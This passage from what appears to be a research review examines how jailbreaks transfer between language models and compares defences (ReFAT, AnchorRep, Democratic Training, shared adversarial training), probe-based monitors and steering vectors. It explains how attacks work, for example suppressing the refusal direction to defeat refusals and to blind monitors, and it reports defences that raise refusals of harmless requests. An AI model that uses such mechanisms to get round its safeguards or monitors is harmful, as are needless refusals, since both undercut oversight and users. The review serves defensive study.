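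Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They tested all 190 pairs of 20 models, averaging the results of predicting from each model to the other. The predictions were always good for the most similar pairs, but ranged from good to poor for less similar ones. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary for it.

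The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that it strengthens with size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so the comparison uses just 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Models from the same family also tend to be similar and to have had similar safety training, which could itself explain why the same jailbreaks work on them.

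An intervention helps to rule this out. For three pairs of models from different families, the researchers trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks, but it did include the imitating model's own refusals, so that it would not lose them. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated. This held for both existing jailbreaks and new ones computed for the imitating model.

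Training one model to imitate another on harmless data evidently gives them more weaknesses in common, so jailbreaks do not depend only on gaps in a particular model's safety training. It is less clear that the activations are responsible. Imitation changes a model's answers as well as its activations, and by the rotation argument two models with similar functions would respond similarly to the same text even if their activations differed. The similarity between activations also rose sharply and then levelled off early in training, while transfer followed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

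### The same relations in different coordinates

Angell and colleagues connect their results with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If the hypothesis is right, the shared-feature claim should become more accurate as models improve. The nearest-neighbour measure also comes from the work of Huh and colleagues.

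However, the measure compares relations between inputs, not the directions themselves. Gupta and colleagues measured both for pairs of language models. To compare relations, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes the inner product between the activations for every two texts in each model, then checks whether the two resulting tables match. A rotation leaves all inner products unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the first network might have the activations (2, 1) for one text and (0, 1) for another, which have an inner product of 1. The second network would have (1, −2) and (1, 0), which also have an inner product of 1. The networks would therefore be identical according to CKA, although adding the same vector to both has different effects.

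Independently developed language models showed a similar contrast. CKA was as high as 0.99 for some pairs but only about 0.4 for others, while the average cosine similarity of their activations stayed below 0.05. Some of these models therefore seem to place texts in nearly the same arrangement, but in unrelated coordinates.

The figure of 0.99 should be treated with caution because Gupta and colleagues used only 100 texts. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any two random sets of 100 would produce similar tables of inner products. A rough calculation with the standard formula, not taken from the study, gives about 0.98 for two unrelated sets in 4,096 dimensions if activations vary equally in all directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, as the scores near 0.4 confirm, so 0.98 is not the right baseline for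 them. The nearest-neighbour results, with 10,000 requests and a chance level of 0.005, are better evidence that separately developed models share relations.

Gupta and colleagues speculate that if models do converge, a single change to the activations might one day work on many of them. That would require more than the convergence these measures detect, because nearest-neighbour comparisons and CKA both ignore rotation. Two models could match perfectly on both measures even if one model's activations were a random rotation of the other's. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector copied between them would then keep only about 1.2% of its effect. Both models could have a refusal direction that plays the same role and relates to every other direction in the same way, but each would still need its own vector.

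## Whether shared directions make models easier to defend and steer

If a few shared directions cause a model's weakness, developers who know those directions should be able to remove the weakness permanently and with little effort. Defences test this claim only if researchers also try attacks computed for the defended model, since an old perturbation may fail just because the defence has moved the sensitive directions. Knowing the directions might also let people predict when a perturbation will work, or explain how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, but a defence can block attacks without helping with either.

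### Perturbations shared by a group of pictures

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on ten fixed universal perturbations, new ones still fooled it. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suspect that networks overfit to such a fixed set. Computing a new universal perturbation after every training step would avoid the problem but take far too long. Standard adversarial training instead computes a separate perturbation for each picture at every step and trains the network to classify the perturbed pictures correctly.

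Training a network against separate perturbations for each picture is a stricter defence than universal perturbations require. Suppose a network misclassifies one picture if the perturbation's first entry reaches 1, and another if it reaches −1. If the perturbation's size is limited to 1, separate perturbations can fool the network on both pictures, but a shared one can fool it on only one, because its first entry can't be both 1 and −1. A network trained against separate perturbations may therefore lose accuracy by learning to resist combinations of errors that no universal perturbation could cause.

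Shared adversarial training divides each batch into groups, for example of 64 pictures, and computes one perturbation per group. It takes no longer than standard adversarial training. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 for the 2017 retraining method.

To measure robustness, Mummadi and colleagues computed new universal perturbations against each defended network and looked for the smallest L-infinity norm at which a perturbation caused errors on 75% of pictures. On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255, this norm rose from 14.9 to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 when they let accuracy fall from 93% to 90%. On 200 ImageNet classes, it rose from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. The perturbations large enough to fool the defended networks were clearly visible, though a better search might find smaller ones that work.

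The researchers also tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, using perturbations that made it output the labels of a specific other scene. The norm needed for a universal perturbation rose from about 20 to 63 with standard adversarial training and to 112 with the shared version. Input-specific perturbations needed a larger norm after standard training (11) than after shared training (6).

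Mummadi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of perturbation can do. An input-specific perturbation can both add patterns from the target scene and erase edges in the original picture. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the positions of edges vary from picture to picture. Training on universal perturbations therefore mostly makes the network robust to added patterns.

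This supports the idea that universal perturbations share a mechanism, and the defence takes fairly little compute. But the defence doesn't identify the sensitive directions in input space. It searches for new perturbations throughout training, which would be unnecessary if a short, fixed list of directions were enough.

### Spreading the decision over more units

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, make a more specific assumption about what happens inside the network. They propose that a universal perturbation lets a few features dominate the prediction. To measure this, they convert a layer's activations into shares p that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy,

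H = −Σ p log p.

With four units, equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. In deep layers, pictures with a targeted universal perturbation had clearly lower entropy than clean pictures.

Democratic Training alters clean pictures so that their entropy in a late layer falls, then trains the network to label the altered pictures correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training pictures and doesn't require universal perturbations or knowledge of the attacker's target. Across seven image classifiers, the average attack success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 2 percentage points. TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, did about as well against the attacks but lowered accuracy by 11 points.

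Sun and colleagues then recomputed the perturbations for six of the repaired networks. The new perturbations succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, with rates from 5.8% to 40.9% across the networks. That average is about eight times the rate for the original perturbations on repaired networks, though the researchers call it very low. The same method had succeeded 81.3% of the time before the repair, so most of the improvement lasted. The defence was weaker against untargeted perturbations, which still changed 30% of labels on average and 56% on VGG-19, even without being recomputed.

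One of their tests casts doubt on the entropy explanation. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the average entropy was 7.1 for clean pictures and 5.6 for pictures with an ordinary universal perturbation. The researchers also made a perturbation that left the entropy at 7.07, and it produced the chosen label 75.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the ordinary one. A universal perturbation can therefore work without lowering entropy, although a few features might still dominate in a way that entropy doesn't measure.

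These entropy-preserving perturbations succeeded less than 1% of the time on the repaired network, so the defence worked against them even though the explanation for it seems to fail in this case. But they were probably not adapted to the repair. In the same test, the ordinary perturbation succeeded only 0.1% of the time on the repaired ResNet-50, while one recomputed for that network succeeded 11.5% of the time.

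### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first tested whether attacks on language models depend on the refusal direction. They collected successful attacks of four kinds, including GCG suffixes, on three chat models. When they reset the activations along the refusal direction to the average level for plain harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

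This is stronger evidence than the correlation Ball and colleagues found between suffix push and success, because it involves an intervention. But adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga, so restoring it might stop an attack that had worked in some other way.

The researchers' defence, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on some of the harmful requests during training, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The direction changes as the model learns, so they recalculate it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Once training is over, they no longer remove it. The table shows attack success rates before and after training, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

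| Model | GCG suffixes | Requests reworded by another model | Refusal direction removed | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 92.8% → 18.8% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

Training on the same refusals without removing the direction was much less effective, leaving GCG's success rate on Gemma at 54.7%. Mistral became slightly more cautious after ReFAT, answering 88.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 92.4%.

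Knowing the direction greatly reduced the computation the defence needed. A rival method, which searches for the most damaging change to each request's embeddings, needed roughly nine times as much as ReFAT. On the three models, ReFAT reduced GCG's success rate to between 12% and 17%, and the rival method reduced it to between 12% and 20%. Reworded requests succeeded 9% to 22% of the time against ReFAT, compared with 15% to 46% against the rival method. ReFAT's lead was largest when the refusal direction was missing, which is the situation it trains for.

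Yu and colleagues ran the attacks on the trained models but did not report an attack designed to defeat the defence. They also did not test removing several refusal directions at once from a trained model, although Wollschläger and colleagues later found several in other chat models. Some suffixes still worked on the trained Llama model, often when they led it to answer in another language or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

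ReFAT also reduces the model's reliance on the refusal direction that the method exploits, since the trained model still refuses most harmful requests when that direction is removed. As with image classifiers, the more robust model probably relies on more directions, which makes the low-dimension claim less accurate for it.

### Moving a model away from its neighbours

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AnchorRep* that suffixes transfer between models because the models arrange harmful requests in similar ways. They add a small set of weights to a model and train them to reduce its CKA similarity to a second, unchanged model on 30 harmful requests. The training objective also pulls the activations for harmful requests towards a refusal direction and keeps the responses to harmless requests close to the originals.

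To test transfer between requests, Wertheizer and colleagues took 15 suffixes made on five models and added them to 29 requests they were not made for. On Mistral 7B, the defense reduced the success rate from 51.3% to 1.8%. Some of the suffixes came from other models, so this result also includes some transfer between models. The defense had little room to improve the other models. Without it, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B complied less than 1% of the time, and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters complied 5.3% of the time. They infer that this kind of universality reflects weak safety training and is not a basic property of such models.

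The defense also helped Mistral most in a larger test of transfer between models, where the attack success rate on Mistral fell from 36% to 1.1%. The rates for the other four models were below 3% before the defense. Mistral's MMLU score dropped by 1.5 points, and its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that look suspicious rose by 4.1 points. Some defended models gave fluent answers with no usable content, which the researchers counted as safe after checking them by hand.

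They also computed attacks directly on the defended models. The table shows the success rates of three of the five methods on the original and defended models.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Changes to the embeddings | Requests reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 2% | 68% → 40% | 50% → 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% → 40% | 82% → 40% | 58% → 58% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86% → 54% | 94% → 88% | 70% → 56% |
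| Qwen 1.5 14B | 42% → 10% | 90% → 86% | 14% → 12% |
| Phi-3 14B | 54% → 42% | 60% → 52% | 48% → 48% |

The defence helped in 21 of 25 combinations of model and method and made none worse. The defended Mistral became almost immune to suffixes made beforehand, but new suffixes still worked on 40% of requests, so it evidently kept the weakness that suffixes exploit.

It is also unclear whether pushing the models apart is what blocks the transferred suffixes. When Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral without the term that pushes them apart, none of the transferred attacks succeeded, so the remaining terms were enough. However, refusals of harmless requests rose by 32.4 points without the term, compared with 4.1 with it. Mistral's similarity to the other model on requests with suffixes was almost the same with the term (0.35) as without it (0.36). The term therefore seems to reduce unnecessary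 refusals more than it blocks suffixes.

The researchers' evidence that similar representations cause transfer is also mixed. Within families of models, higher CKA similarity went with more transfer (rank correlation 0.91), but between families the correlation was −0.34. If similarity were the general cause of transfer, both correlations should be positive.

### Directions as monitors

A direction can also be useful without any change to the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and the simplest kind measures how far they lie along one direction. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation.

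In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes trained on artificial conversations identified real ones in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91 on kinds of data they had not been trained on, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models given the text.

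Results from late 2026 are also encouraging. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) detected sabotage better than every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, and they cost much less to run. They also did relatively well on more capable models. But a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs, and it might miss a tendency that appears only when the model adopts a particular persona.

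The same paper notes that false positives are a practical problem. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* therefore recommends using probes as a first filter, then checking whatever they flag with a monitor that uses more compute.

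Monitoring can work well even when a behaviour does not depend on a single direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a move towards probes that use attention or combine readings over time, which suggests that a single linear reading often misses useful information. A direction that predicts a behaviour also may not cause it, so removing that direction may not stop the behaviour.

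Monitors also depend on the model and setting they were built for. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe for a specific model and a fixed policy. It leaves open whether the probe would work in other deployed systems or against a model that tries to avoid detection. An input that suppresses the refusal direction would also lower the reading of any monitor that relied on that direction alone.

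### Directions as controls

Steering changes a particular behaviour by adding a direction to a model's activations or removing one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied when this works, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average for many behaviours, but on some questions it did nothing or had the opposite effect.

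Each vector was the average of the differences between activations for pairs of contrasting answers. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have the average (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.71 with it, so the average describes them much less well.

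Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Developers can check both properties before they steer. Braun suggests that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. In another test, seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well, so several directions can have a similar effect, as with refusal.

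Even successful steering can affect other behaviours. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered refusal, hallucination and bias, then measured the effects on other abilities and attitudes. Social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery, worsened by up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on questions of everyday morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. These are the worst cases, and the effects varied in size with the model and method. But they occurred even though the researchers had rejected settings that noticeably changed the models' predictions on ordinary instructions.

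Siu and colleagues tested removing refusal but not adding it, because earlier work had shown that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse indiscriminately. So the direction is more immediately useful to an attacker, who wants the model to stop refusing, than to a developer, who wants it to refuse only some requests. The attacker needs access to the model's activations or weights, so the risk is greatest for open models. Developers can still use the direction during training, as ReFAT does.

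### Predicting, blocking and explaining

Side effects would be less of a problem if developers could predict them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured them for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They found a reliable steering direction for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. They steered each of those behaviours in turn, while another language model scored all 67 on a four-point scale.

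Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The side effects followed a few patterns. Their participation ratio was just under 5, compared with 23 to 26 after the researchers shuffled the data. One pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and brief answers, explained about 64% of the variation.

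This is good evidence that steering effects are low-dimensional, but it makes precise control harder. If dozens of behaviours rise and fall together, a developer can't easily change one without changing the others.

Comparing the steering vectors did not predict the side effects well. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best alternative explained 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, while the side effects can be opposite. One model disclosed uncertainty more often when steered towards thoroughness, but became less thorough when steered towards disclosing uncertainty. Steering with a vector that had low similarity to the refusal direction could also still change refusal.

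Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a change at one layer would affect a later one, then using probes to measure the effect on each behaviour. They estimated both steps from ordinary, unsteered text. For the side effects that the method classed as large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker in 68% to 78% of cases. This supports a modest version of the tractability claim, that directions can help people predict what an intervention will do, but only if they know how the rest of the model processes the change.

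Blocking an attack requires less understanding. Shared adversarial training reduced a weakness without identifying its directions, and both Democratic Training and AnchorRep worked in tests where the proposed mechanism seemed unnecessary. Reducing attention to the user's message blocked most GCG suffixes without establishing how attention relates to the refusal direction. A successful defence is therefore only weak evidence that its designers have found the cause. None of these defences made its model immune, and where researchers tested both old and newly computed perturbations, the new ones were much more effective.

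Explaining ordinary behaviour is the hardest of the three, because the explanation has to hold when nobody is perturbing the model. Refusal is the behaviour that comes closest to being explained by a single direction. Removing one direction stopped many chat models from refusing plain harmful requests, so they must have depended on it in normal use. But a single direction explains refusal much less well in models retrained with ReFAT, so researchers would have to repeat the removal test whenever further training changes how a model refuses.
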